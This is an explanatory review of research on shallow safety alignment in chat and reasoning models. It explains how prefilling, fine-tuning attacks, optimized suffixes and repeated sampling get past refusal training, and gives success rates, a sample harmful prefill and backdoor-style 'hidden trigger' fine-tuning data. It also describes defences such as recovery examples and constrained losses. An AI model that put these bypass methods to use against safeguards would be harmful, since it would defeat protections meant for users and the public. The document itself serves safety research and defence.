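# Shallow safety alignment and early safety judgments in reasoning models

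## How models refuse, and what shallow, deep and early mean

Safety alignment is the part of a language model's training that makes the model refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, drew a distinction that many later papers have taken up. Safety alignment is "shallow" if it mainly changes the first few words a model writes, and "deep" if the model can return to safe behavior after a bad start. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and several research groups want these models to decide whether a request is safe to answer at the very start of that working, or even before it.

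### One token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it takes in the user's request and everything it has written so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and the next step begins. If $x$ is the request and $y_1, y_2, \dots$ are the tokens of the output, the probability of the whole output is a product:

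$$P(y \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x)\; P(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\; P(y_3 \mid x, y_1, y_2) \cdots$$

Each token therefore influences all the tokens after it, and the model cannot delete any of them. An output that opens with "I cannot" will probably continue as a refusal, because text with that opening usually does. An output that opens with "Sure, here is" is more likely to comply with the request. If the opening was a mistake, the model can only correct it by writing more, such as "Actually, I shouldn't help with this."

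A plain chat model begins its reply with the first token it generates, so by then it has to be starting to refuse or comply. A reasoning model writes a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before its answer. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) point out in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that the decision to refuse could therefore come between the request and the trace, anywhere inside the trace, or between the trace and the answer.

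The distinction between models that reason before answering and models that don't is less clear than it used to be. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, the company's recent Claude models adjust how much they think based on the query's difficulty, and most of them answer easy queries directly. Such a model may have a reasoning trace in which to weigh one request but none for the next.

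### How training moves the probabilities

A base model, which has only been pretrained, continues whatever text it receives and does not consistently refuse harmful requests. Developers then train it to refuse, mostly in two ways.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model example requests with example responses and adjust its weights so that each token of the response becomes more probable given the tokens before it. The penalty for each token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability. The penalty is about 4.6 for a token the model gave a 1% chance and about 0.1 for one it gave 90%, so most of the push to change the weights comes from tokens where the model's predictions differ most from the example.

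In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a reward scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward can come from a second model that imitates human preferences, or from a simple rule. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) explains that supervised fine-tuning updates the model per token, while reinforcement learning from human feedback works on whole responses. The responses in reinforcement learning are usually on-policy, meaning that the model being trained wrote them. Supervised examples may come from people or another model, and can contain text that the model being trained would hardly ever write.

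After a developer releases a model, anyone who has its weights, or access to a service that offers fine-tuning, can train it further on their own examples. Researchers call this a fine-tuning attack when the examples pair harmful requests with compliant answers.

### Forcing an opening

Prefilling is an easier intervention that doesn't change the model's weights. Someone other than the model writes the first part of the output, and the model has to continue it. An older help page, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, gives a harmless example. The user asks for Claude's favorite color, and the developer starts the reply with a sentence that says Claude doesn't have one, picks green anyway, and stops at "because". Claude then has to give a reason for liking green.

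The same technique works as an attack if the supplied words are the start of a harmful answer. Researchers can also use it to study how a model continues from a situation it would rarely reach alone. With a reasoning model, the supplied text can go into the trace instead of the answer. Anthropic has blocked the technique in its models since Claude 4.6, which return an error when a request ends in a partly written reply. Nobody can block it in a model with public weights, because whoever runs the model controls the text it continues.

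### What the numbers measure

Attack success rate is the standard measure of failure on harmful requests. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, define it as the proportion of attempts that an evaluator judges successful, but evaluators use different criteria. Some count every response that is not a refusal, while others count only text that could plausibly do harm. In one of the paper's examples, a model asked for fake news writes an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla and adds that it is false. A program that searches for refusal phrases finds none and counts the attack as successful, but a human reader might well not. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that such differences often make comparisons of attack success rates unsupported. A difference between two models tested in the same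 experiment with the same evaluator is more reliable than a difference between results from separate papers.

The counterpart to the attack success rate is the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) treats the two rates as in tension. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero and an over-refusal rate of 100%, so neither rate means much without the other.

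Neither rate shows where in the output training has changed a model. For that, researchers use KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i) \log \frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

Suppose a reply could start with only two tokens, "I" (as in "I cannot") and "Sure". An aligned model gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%, and its base model gives them 10% and 90%. The divergence is then about 1.76, whereas it would be zero if the two models agreed exactly. An experimenter can feed both models the same text, such as a harmful answer someone else wrote, and compute the divergence at every position. High values at the start and values near zero further on would mean that the aligned model, once it is some way into a harmful answer, continues much as the base model would.

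A probe instead uses the model's activations, the long lists of internal numbers it computes as it processes each token. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of those activations to predict something, such as whether the model will end up refusing. If the probe predicts well, the activations contain the relevant information, but the model doesn't necessarily use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) classes a probe's success as correlational evidence, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that a probe can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output. For example, a probe for refusal might be detecting only the topic of the request.

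### Is the start a good place for safety?

Qi and colleagues consider it a weakness when a model's safety depends on the first few tokens of its response, because anyone who can change those tokens can get around it. They propose extending the effect of training further into the response.

Other researchers deliberately focus on the start of the response. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEPATH*, train the model to open its trace with a short safety phrase. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation*, want the model to make the safety judgment before the trace begins. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShallowDefend*, make the disagreement explicit. They accept that a short span at the start sets the course of a response, and conclude that the defender should fill it first, with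 a brief assessment and a stated decision.

"Shallow" and "early" can have at least three meanings here, and the apparent contradiction between these positions may hold for only some of them.

One is timing: how soon can an observer tell whether the model will refuse? A probe on the first token gives one kind of answer. Another comes from cutting a trace off after a sentence or two, letting the model finish it many times over, and counting the refusals. If nearly all the continuations end the same way, the outcome was settled by that point, and if the point lies near the start of the trace this is early settlement. Ri and colleagues note that early predictability is not a fault in itself, since some requests are so clear that no deliberation is needed. Nor does a predictable outcome prove that the model reached it early. Yamaguchi and colleagues observe that a model could make its decision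 inside the trace and still arrive at the same one every time. (Someone who multiplies 17 by 24 on paper gets 408 on every attempt, and a bystander could have predicted it, but the working was still where the answer came from.)

Per-token KL divergence between the model before training and the model after is the natural measure of which token positions training changed. These can differ from the positions the training scored. The same weights compute every position, so training on only the opening tokens of a response can still shift the probabilities of later tokens, and the size of that shift has to be measured.

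Recovery, the last of these, is the change from a wrong opening to the right outcome later in the same output. To test for it, an experimenter has to produce a wrong opening, usually by prefilling, and see whether the model still reaches the right outcome. Observing a model that always starts well doesn't show whether it can recover, because an outcome that is fixed without intervention can still change when someone intervenes.

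Qi and colleagues define shallow alignment by the positions that training changed and deep alignment by the ability to recover, so the terms describe different properties even though they sound like two ends of one scale. The two are plausibly connected, because training that changed only a model's opening words would do little to make it turn back later. But that is an empirical claim and doesn't follow from the definitions. "Early" refers to timing and doesn't imply which positions training changed or whether the model can recover.

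### One request and three imagined models

Qi and colleagues use a test request in which a user asks for detailed instructions on how to break into someone's house. Suppose three hypothetical reasoning models, all simpler than any real model, receive this request. The first judges early whether the request is safe and can correct itself. The second also judges early but cannot correct itself. The third writes most of its reasoning trace before it judges.

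| What the experimenter does | Early, correctable | Early, locked | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the request as it stands | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Trains a probe on the first token of the trace, over many requests | Predicts the outcome well | Predicts the outcome well | Predicts little |
| Looks for the positions that training changed | Throughout the output | The first few tokens | Mostly the end of the trace |
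| Opens the trace with "Easy. Back windows are the place to start" | Turns back and refuses | Carries on and complies | Refuses when it reaches its check |
| Supplies the whole trace and the first words of a compliant answer | Turns back and refuses | Carries on and complies | Carries on and complies |

The three models have the same attack success rate on the plain request, so a developer who tested only that would call them equally safe. The probe separates the late model from the other two but not the correctable model from the locked one, which is the difference that matters once an attacker controls the opening. An early result on the probe therefore doesn't show that a model is fragile, because only one of the two early models is.

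The late model withstands a bad opening because its safety check comes later, but it fails if the experimenter supplies text that runs past the check. Withstanding a bad opening therefore doesn't show that a model is robust, since its weak point may just come later. A real model could also combine these traits in ways the table leaves out. It might recover from one bad sentence but fail after ten, so recovery is better treated as a matter of degree than as a yes or no.

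The same applies to needless refusals. Suppose the user writes instead, "I've locked myself out of my own house. How can I get back in?" A model that reacts to the surface of the request may begin its trace by deciding not to assist a burglary. Here the refusal is the wrong start, and to recover, the model has to notice that the person lives there and suggest a locksmith. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) accounts for both kinds of wrong start, unsafe reasoning about harmful requests and overcautious reasoning about harmless ones. The definition of deep alignment covers only the unsafe kind, so a model that drifts toward refusal from any opening would count as deeply aligned even though it would fail to help this user.

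## Measurements in chat models: safety training in the first few tokens

Qi and colleagues introduced the idea of shallow safety alignment in a paper first released in June 2024. They studied two families of open models, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, because they judged the safety training of these models closest to that of leading commercial ones. Neither family writes a reasoning trace, so all the measurements concern the reply itself. The machine learning conference ICLR published the paper in 2025 and named it one of three Outstanding Papers.

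Before the effect had a name, several known attacks were already exploiting it by getting a model to start its reply with words like "Sure, here is". The paper gave a single explanation for these and some other attacks, although Qi and colleagues add in the published version that this explanation doesn't account for every vulnerability.

### The test set and the judge

Most of the measurements use HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of harmful use. A model answers each instruction, and GPT-4 reads the instruction and the answer and scores the answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5. Only answers that score 5 count as harmful. An answer that gives away something useful but scores 4 therefore counts as safe, so the percentages below are lower than a stricter judge would report.

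For each family, Qi and colleagues compare a base model with the chat model the developer made from it, such as Llama-2-7B with Llama-2-7B-Chat. Both have about seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

### Stock openings

The chat models nearly always began their refusals with the same few words. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the 330 instructions, and Gemma-7B-1.1-IT began with "I am unable" on 96.7%. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) made a similar count for the same Llama model in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, using 50 requests from AdvBench, another collection of harmful instructions. Every refusal started with "I", and 96% began with "I cannot fulfill" and the other 4% with "I apologize".

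This could have been just a stylistic habit, so Qi and colleagues tested how much the openings matter. They had the base models, which have had no safety training, continue from them.

| Opening supplied to the base model | Harmful answers, Llama-2-7B | Harmful answers, Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
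| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With no opening supplied, the chat models gave harmful answers 0% (Llama) and 2.1% (Gemma) of the time. Supplying the first five words of a reply therefore gave a model without safety training roughly the same rate of harmful answers as its developer's full safety training did.

This shows that a shortcut exists, since training that only made replies more likely to open with a refusal would do well on a standard safety test. To find out whether Meta's and Google's training had worked this way, the researchers had to compare the chat models with their base models further into a reply.

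### Where the chat models differ from their base models

To get harmful answers for both models to read, Qi and colleagues had a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo without working safeguards respond to each of the 330 instructions. They then fed each instruction $x$ and its harmful answer $y$ to both models, and at every position $k$ computed

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

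where $y_{<k}$ is the part of the answer before position $k$, and $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ are the probabilities that the chat model and the base model give to the next token.

In both families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Partway through a harmful answer, a chat model predicts the next token much as its base model does. Qi and colleagues attribute this to a lack of training on replies that start with harmful content and then turn into refusals.

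*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) later formally defined shallow safety alignment by two conditions: the model is well aligned over its first few tokens, and training has left it close to the base model on later tokens. The refusal counts are evidence for the first condition, and the KL curve is evidence mainly for the second.

### Getting past the opening

If a chat model resembles its base model after the first few tokens, it should start to behave like the base model when someone else supplies those tokens. Qi and colleagues tested this by prefilling the reply with the first $k$ tokens of the same harmful answers and letting Llama-2-7B-Chat write the rest. Its attack success rate rose from near zero to 42.1% with 5 tokens supplied, 51.5% with 10, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40.

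Most of the rise comes from the first five tokens, and the next 35 add only about 15 percentage points, which matches the shape of the KL curve. Even after 40 tokens of a harmful answer the model didn't write, 43% of its replies scored below the judge's top score. The chat model could still sometimes recover, or at least be unhelpful, so "locked" is too strong a word for it.

Two other attacks were comparably effective. One adds a string of characters to the end of the request, optimized by a program to make a compliant opening more likely, and it succeeded on 36.5% of the HEx-PHI instructions. The other repeats the request many times under different sampling settings and keeps the worst answer, and it succeeded on 54.9%. Qi and colleagues attribute both results to the same weakness, since each attack gives the model another chance to start with something other than a refusal. This explanation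 is less certain than it is for prefilling, because neither attack controls the opening directly and an optimized string might affect the model in other ways too.

### Six steps of further training

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates to the weights, 76.4% after four, and 87.9% after six.

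During this training they recorded three things at each token position: the penalty, how strongly it pushed the weights, and the divergence between the changing model and the original chat model. All three were largest over the first few tokens. This is expected in supervised fine-tuning, because the chat model gives a compliant opening a tiny probability, which makes the penalty there large. The later tokens of a harmful answer are already fairly likely given the earlier ones, so they need little pushing. The attack therefore changes the model fastest in the opening tokens, which is also where safety training had most of its effect.

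Fine-tuning on harmless data can have a weaker form of the same effect. A dataset that turns questions into database queries raised the attack success rate to 13.6% in the first ten updates, and a dataset of dialogue summaries raised it to 22.1%. After more than 600 updates, the rates were only slightly higher, at 14.9% and 25.5%. Qi and colleagues suspect that this effect also comes from the opening of the response. Llama-2-7B-Chat had learned to begin its answers to ordinary requests with phrases like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the examples in these datasets go straight to the answer. The mismatch produces large corrections at the first few positions, which may also disturb the openings of refusals.

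They offer this as a hypothesis, but one of their side experiments fits it well. Raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten updates, which made the early corrections smaller, lowered the attack success rate from 15.4% to 3.3% after training on the database queries, and from 23.4% to 3.8% after training on the dialogue summaries. (These figures come from a separate set of runs, so the higher ones differ a little from those above.) The gradual increase made no difference after training on the harmful examples, where the rate stayed at 89%.

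### Recovery examples

The first of the paper's two remedies tries to make the alignment deeper. Suppose $h$ is a harmful answer whose first token is $h_1$. The probability that the model writes all of it is

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Training can reduce this product to zero by making the first factor zero, even if the second stays at one. The model would then never write the harmful answer on its own, but would always finish it if someone supplied the first token. To prevent the model from finishing it, training has to lower the probability of the rest of the answer given any number of its opening tokens.

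Qi and colleagues do this with safety recovery examples, each of which combines a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. The model is given the request and the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer, and training makes it more likely to continue with the refusal. For the burglary request, an example might read "Easy. Back windows are the place to I cannot fulfill your request." The refusal starts right after the $k$-th token, often in the middle of a sentence. Neither usual source of training data contains examples like this, because no human annotator would write one and a model that refuses reliably would almost never produce one during reinforcement learning.

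The full training objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,h,r)\sim D_H,\; k\sim P_k}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}_{(x',y')\sim D_B}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

Half the time $k$ is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal example, and otherwise it is a random whole number from 1 to 100. The penalty applies only to the refusal tokens, so the model isn't trained to write the harmful part. $D_H$ contains 256 harmful requests, each with its two answers. $D_B$ contains harmless instructions with the answers Llama-2-7B-Chat gave before this training, and is included to preserve the model's ordinary behavior. The weight $\alpha$ is 0.2.

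After this training the KL divergence from the base model was much higher at the later tokens of harmful answers, and the attacks did worse:

| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Before | After recovery examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Prefilling, 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized string, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
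| Optimized string, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The improvement was largest against prefilling, which is also the least surprising result. The requests were new to the model, but it had trained on the same kind of interruption, at lengths well within the range of 1 to 100 tokens. The other attacks look nothing like the training examples, so improvement against them is better evidence of a general change. That improvement was large against varied sampling but only partial against optimized strings, which suggests that deeper alignment removes some but not all of the model's weakness to these strings.

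The model became only slightly less useful. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers to general instructions with those of an older OpenAI model, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. Because those instructions are ordinary, the win rate wouldn't show whether the model had started refusing more harmless requests that look dangerous.

Meta has not released the pipeline it used to align Llama 2, so Qi and colleagues had to add recovery examples to a model that was already aligned. They consider this worse than including the examples from the beginning.

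Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) retested the method on the same model in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*. Prefilling succeeded 23.0% of the time before the recovery examples and 0.8% after. The starting rate was lower than in the original paper and the tests differed, but this second group also found the method effective.

### Guarding the opening

The other remedy doesn't try to move safety anywhere. If a model's safety depends on its opening tokens, then a company that lets customers fine-tune its model could protect those tokens while leaving the rest free to change. Qi and colleagues wrote a training loss for this purpose:

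$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[-\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \frac{2}{\beta_t}\log \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)\right]$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is the model before the customer's fine-tuning. The number $\beta_t$ sets how strongly the loss protects position $t$.

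The loss is easier to follow through its effect on the weights. At each position it gives the same push as ordinary fine-tuning, multiplied by a factor

$$w_t = \frac{2}{1+\rho_t^{\,\beta_t}}, \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

At the beginning the two models are identical, so $\rho_t$ and the factor are both 1. If training then raises a token's probability from 1% to 50%, $\rho_t$ becomes 50. With $\beta_t = 0.1$ the factor is still about 0.8, and training continues almost as usual. With $\beta_t = 2$ the factor is 0.0008, and training at that position practically stops. Qi and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second through fifth, and 0.1 for all later tokens.

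They tested the loss on Llama-2-7B-Chat with several kinds of fine-tuning data, then repeated the tests on the model that had already been trained on recovery examples. The table gives the attack success rate after fine-tuning. The "obedient identity" data trains the model to describe itself as absolutely obedient. The "hidden trigger" data trains it to comply with harmful requests only when they contain a secret phrase, which the test includes.

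| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary loss | Recovery examples, then ordinary loss | Constrained loss | Recovery examples, then constrained loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| Obedient identity | 79.5% | 53.9% | 8.1% | 3.0% |
| Hidden trigger | 90.9% | 80.0% | 10.9% | 12.7% |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 2.1% | 3.2% | 1.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% | 3.2% | 0.9% |
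| Math problems | 3.3% | 0.9% | 2.0% | 0.3% |

Recovery examples protected the model well against accidental damage from harmless data. They helped much less against deliberate attacks, where more than half of the harmful requests still succeeded. This was the deepened model's main remaining weakness. Further training can teach a model to stop turning back from a bad start. Prateek Mittal, a co-author, says in Princeton University's *Why it’s so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deep alignment is necessary for more robust defenses but not sufficient.

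The constrained loss did far better against deliberate attacks. On Gemma, it cut the rate for harmful examples from 81.6% to 1.9%. But Llama learned its intended task less well with the constrained loss, which lowered its accuracy on the math problems from 41.7% to 37.4%. Gemma's accuracy did not change.

Results depend heavily on where the constraint is applied. With a weak setting of 0.1 at every position, harmful fine-tuning succeeded 86.2% of the time. With a strong setting of 2 at every position, it succeeded only 0.5% of the time, but accuracy on the math problems fell to 2.1%, far below the 25.5% the model scored before any fine-tuning. An intermediate setting of 0.5 at every position protected reasonably well against harmful examples, but the hidden trigger still worked 24.3% of the time.

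I think this comparison is better evidence for shallow alignment than the KL curve, because it comes from an intervention.

 

The model trained on harmful text at almost full strength at every position past the fifth token, but it still refused because the openings of its responses had not changed. Nothing in the loss keeps the later tokens safe, so a model trained this way should be at least as vulnerable to prefilling attacks as before.

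The protection also depends on raising the learning rate gradually at the start of training. Because the factor $w_t$ is 1 at the beginning, the first few updates are as strong as in ordinary fine-tuning and can break the alignment before the constraint takes effect. Without the gradual rise, fine-tuning on harmful examples succeeded 29.1% of the time and fine-tuning on the obedient identity 69.6%. The method works only when the defender runs the training, since someone who has downloaded the weights can use the ordinary loss.

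Later defenses also accept that safety depends mostly on the first few tokens. Gu and colleagues collect the first tokens of a model's own refusals and force every reply to start with one of them. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, that token is nearly always "I". They force only one token because longer forced openings make helpful answers worse, and they also apply the method to Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) drops the fixed count of five positions. It compares Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with its base model to find the tokens on which safe replies most depend, and constrains those during fine-tuning. *No, of Course I Can!* (2025) shows that all such methods are limited, because harmful fine-tuning does not have to work through the opening tokens.

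### Newer chat models

The basic pattern seen in Llama 2 and the first Gemma has appeared again in newer models, even though the successors to those two have had more safety training. Bach and colleagues found that the divergence between Llama-3.1-8B's aligned and base versions fell from about 1.8 at the early positions to about 0.5 at the late ones. Prefilling with harmful openings succeeded on 90.1% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 85.9% to Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and 96.1% to Qwen-3-8B, but only 23.0% to the older Llama-2-7B-Chat in the same experiments.

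These figures are high partly because the supplied text was long. In a separate test with only four supplied tokens, the rate for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 47.5%. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested 50 open-weight models from six providers and found all of them vulnerable, with larger models generally no safer than smaller ones. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) still describes alignment after pretraining as fundamentally shallow, and deep alignment as an open challenge. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) partly attributes the problem to the expectation that a well-aligned model should refuse instantly, which leaves the model unprepared when it doesn't refuse at once.

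A more complicated picture comes from Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of responses and makes the safe one more likely relative to the unsafe one. Their starting points were versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B whose built-in refusals somebody had removed, so that any safety in the result had to come from the new training. In place of KL divergence they measured how much less likely training had made each token $y_t$ of an unsafe response:

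$$\delta(t) = \log \frac{p_{\text{before}}(y_t)}{p_{\text{after}}(y_t)}$$

Here $p_{\text{before}}$ and $p_{\text{after}}$ are the model's probabilities for the token before and after safety training, given the request and the earlier part of the response.

Unlike KL divergence, this measure shows the direction of the change. A positive value means that the aligned model gives the unsafe token a lower probability. Between positions 20 and 100, standard DPO produced an average of 3.3, or a probability about 27 times lower. Training in three stages, from easy pairs to hard ones, produced an average of 9.0, or a probability about 8,000 times lower.

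So standard DPO reached well past the opening in these models, at least on unsafe responses from the same datasets as the training examples, but it did not make the models robust. Prefilling still succeeded 41.6% of the time on Llama, 60.0% on Qwen and 34.2% on Yi. Staged training lowered these rates to 29.1%, 23.5% and 15.3%. Kumar and colleagues attribute the drop to deeper suppression. The two occurred together, but staged training may have changed other things as well. The measure also covers only the exact words of a given unsafe response. A model could make those words thousands of times less likely while making an equally harmful paraphrase more likely.

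### What a KL curve can and cannot show

A per-token KL curve shows fairly directly at which positions training changed the model's output on a particular text, which is one of the three questions from the introduction. The curve can overstate or understate alignment depth in the full sense, which includes the ability to recover, though many papers treat it as a measure of that depth.

An aligned model can recover well from a partly written harmful answer even if it diverges little from the base model at late positions. Suppose that, partway through such an answer, the base model has a 0.1% chance of turning back at each token and the aligned model has a 3% chance. If the two otherwise agree, the divergence at each position is only about 0.07, which would look negligible next to an early peak of 1.8. But over 100 tokens, the aligned model has a 95% chance of turning back at least once, compared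 with about 10% for the base model.

High divergence doesn't mean that the model is returning to a refusal. Bach and colleagues found a late value of 0.5 for Llama-3.1-8B, about seven times the one in this invented example. Prefilling still worked on nine requests out of ten, so the aligned model mostly wasn't refusing at those positions.

Much of this may have been formatting. Bach and colleagues listed the tokens that the base model still preferred more strongly than the aligned model did, and most were punctuation, common words and structural elements. The number of such tokens fell from 45 at the first positions to 35 from position 15 onward in harmful contexts, and from 30 to 25 in harmless ones, so the decline is not specific to safety. For this comparison they paired a Llama 3.1 base model with a Llama 3 chat model, so some of the differences may come from the change of version. *Extracting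 and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reports that, for alignment in general, base and aligned models also differ most over roughly the first ten tokens, and that a simple linear addition to the base model's output layer removes nearly all of the difference there.

A curve on harmful text therefore needs to be compared with one on harmless text. With *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a method for training reasoning models, divergence from the base model stays high throughout on safety data and low on general data. This rules out a change in style that affects all replies equally, but not a change in format that appears only when a request looks dangerous.

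The shape of the divergence curve can change completely with the comparison model. Ma and colleagues, whose models write an assessment and a decision before they answer, compared their aligned model with two others. Its divergence from an unaligned model that used the same format was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. Its divergence from the base model was high from the first token to the last. This second curve mostly reflects the format, because the base model begins answering at once and the other two don't. On its own, it might suggest that alignment affects the whole reply, but the unaligned model's divergence from the base model was also high throughout.

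A KL curve compares only output probabilities. A model's activations can still indicate that a text is harmful when the model's next-token probabilities are close to the base model's. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) builds a defense on such signals deep inside a response.

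## Theory: why training concentrates at the start, and what follows for reasoning

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both train on the whole response, yet safety training mostly changes the first few tokens. Researchers have proposed several explanations, which rest on different assumptions, some of them less plausible for a long reasoning trace than for a short refusal.

### A model that rarely starts badly

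Qi and colleagues give the simplest explanation. Reinforcement learning scores responses the model wrote itself. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal when it gets a harmful request, it almost never writes a harmful opening, so training almost never penalizes what would follow one. Supervised fine-tuning leaves the same gap because people who write example responses don't start giving a harmful answer and then refuse.

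A toy model with two numbers makes the argument easier to examine. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Let $m$ be the chance that a model opens wrongly on a harmful request, and $r$ the chance that it later corrects a wrong opening. The chance of a harmful answer is then

$$H = m(1-r)$$

An attacker who forces a wrong opening sets $m$ to 1, which leaves $H = 1-r$.

| | $m$ | $r$ | Harm, ordinary request | Harm, forced opening |
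|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts well, never corrects | 2% | 0% | 2% | 100% |
| Starts worse, usually corrects | 10% | 95% | 0.5% | 5% |

The second model opens wrongly five times as often and is still safer in both columns. (The toy model assumes that a good opening always ends well, and that a model corrects an opening someone else wrote as often as one of its own. Neither has to be true.)

Raising $r$ by one percentage point lowers $H$ by $m$ percentage points. That is 0.7 points early in training, when $m$ might be 70%, but only 0.02 points once $m$ has fallen to 2%. Wrong openings also become rarer in the training samples. Among 1,000 responses to harmful requests (often called rollouts), about 100 have wrong openings at $m = 0.10$, but only about 20 do at $m = 0.02$. If $r$ is 5%, about one of those 20 turns back. Reinforcement learning teaches the model to turn back by rewarding such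 responses, and if $r$ is zero there are none to reward.

In the toy model, training teaches little self-correction even early on, when mistakes are still common. Suppose $m$ starts at 70% and $r$ at 5%, and training moves the log-odds of each, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, in proportion to how much the move would reduce $H$. By the time $m$ reaches 2%, $r$ has only risen to about 7.5%, so a forced opening would still lead to harm more than 92% of the time.

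Early judgment and deep alignment could conflict during training. Teaching a reasoning model to judge requests correctly at the start lowers $m$, which is good in itself, but it also removes most of the mistakes from which the model could have learned to correct itself. A trained model can still have both $m = 0.02$ and $r = 0.95$, which would give 0.1% harm on ordinary requests and 5% under a forced opening. Developers can get there by supplying wrong openings instead of waiting for the model to produce them, so that the training pressure on $r$ no longer depends on $m$. Qi and colleagues do this with their recovery examples, and Peng and colleagues do it for reasoning traces with a method called RECAP.

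In the toy model, being good at late correction also weakens the incentive to improve openings. Lowering $m$ by one point reduces $H$ by $1-r$ points, which is only 0.05 points if the model already corrects 95% of its wrong openings. A reward that depends only on the outcome therefore favors whichever the model is already better at, early judgment or late correction.

### Where the outcome is still open

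A more general version of the argument comes from Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). Young considers training that minimizes expected harm plus a penalty for moving away from the base model:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Harm}(y)] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_\theta \,\|\, P_{\text{base}})$$

The derivation follows the expected harm as a reply unfolds. Let $h_t$ be the expected harm once the model has written $t$ tokens, averaged over all the ways it might continue. For the burglary request, $h_0$ might be 2%. It drops to almost zero if the reply opens with "I cannot" and jumps to almost 100% if it opens with "Easy. Back windows". Young shows that the push which training gives the weights $\theta$ is a sum with one term per position:

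$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Harm}] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y_t}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

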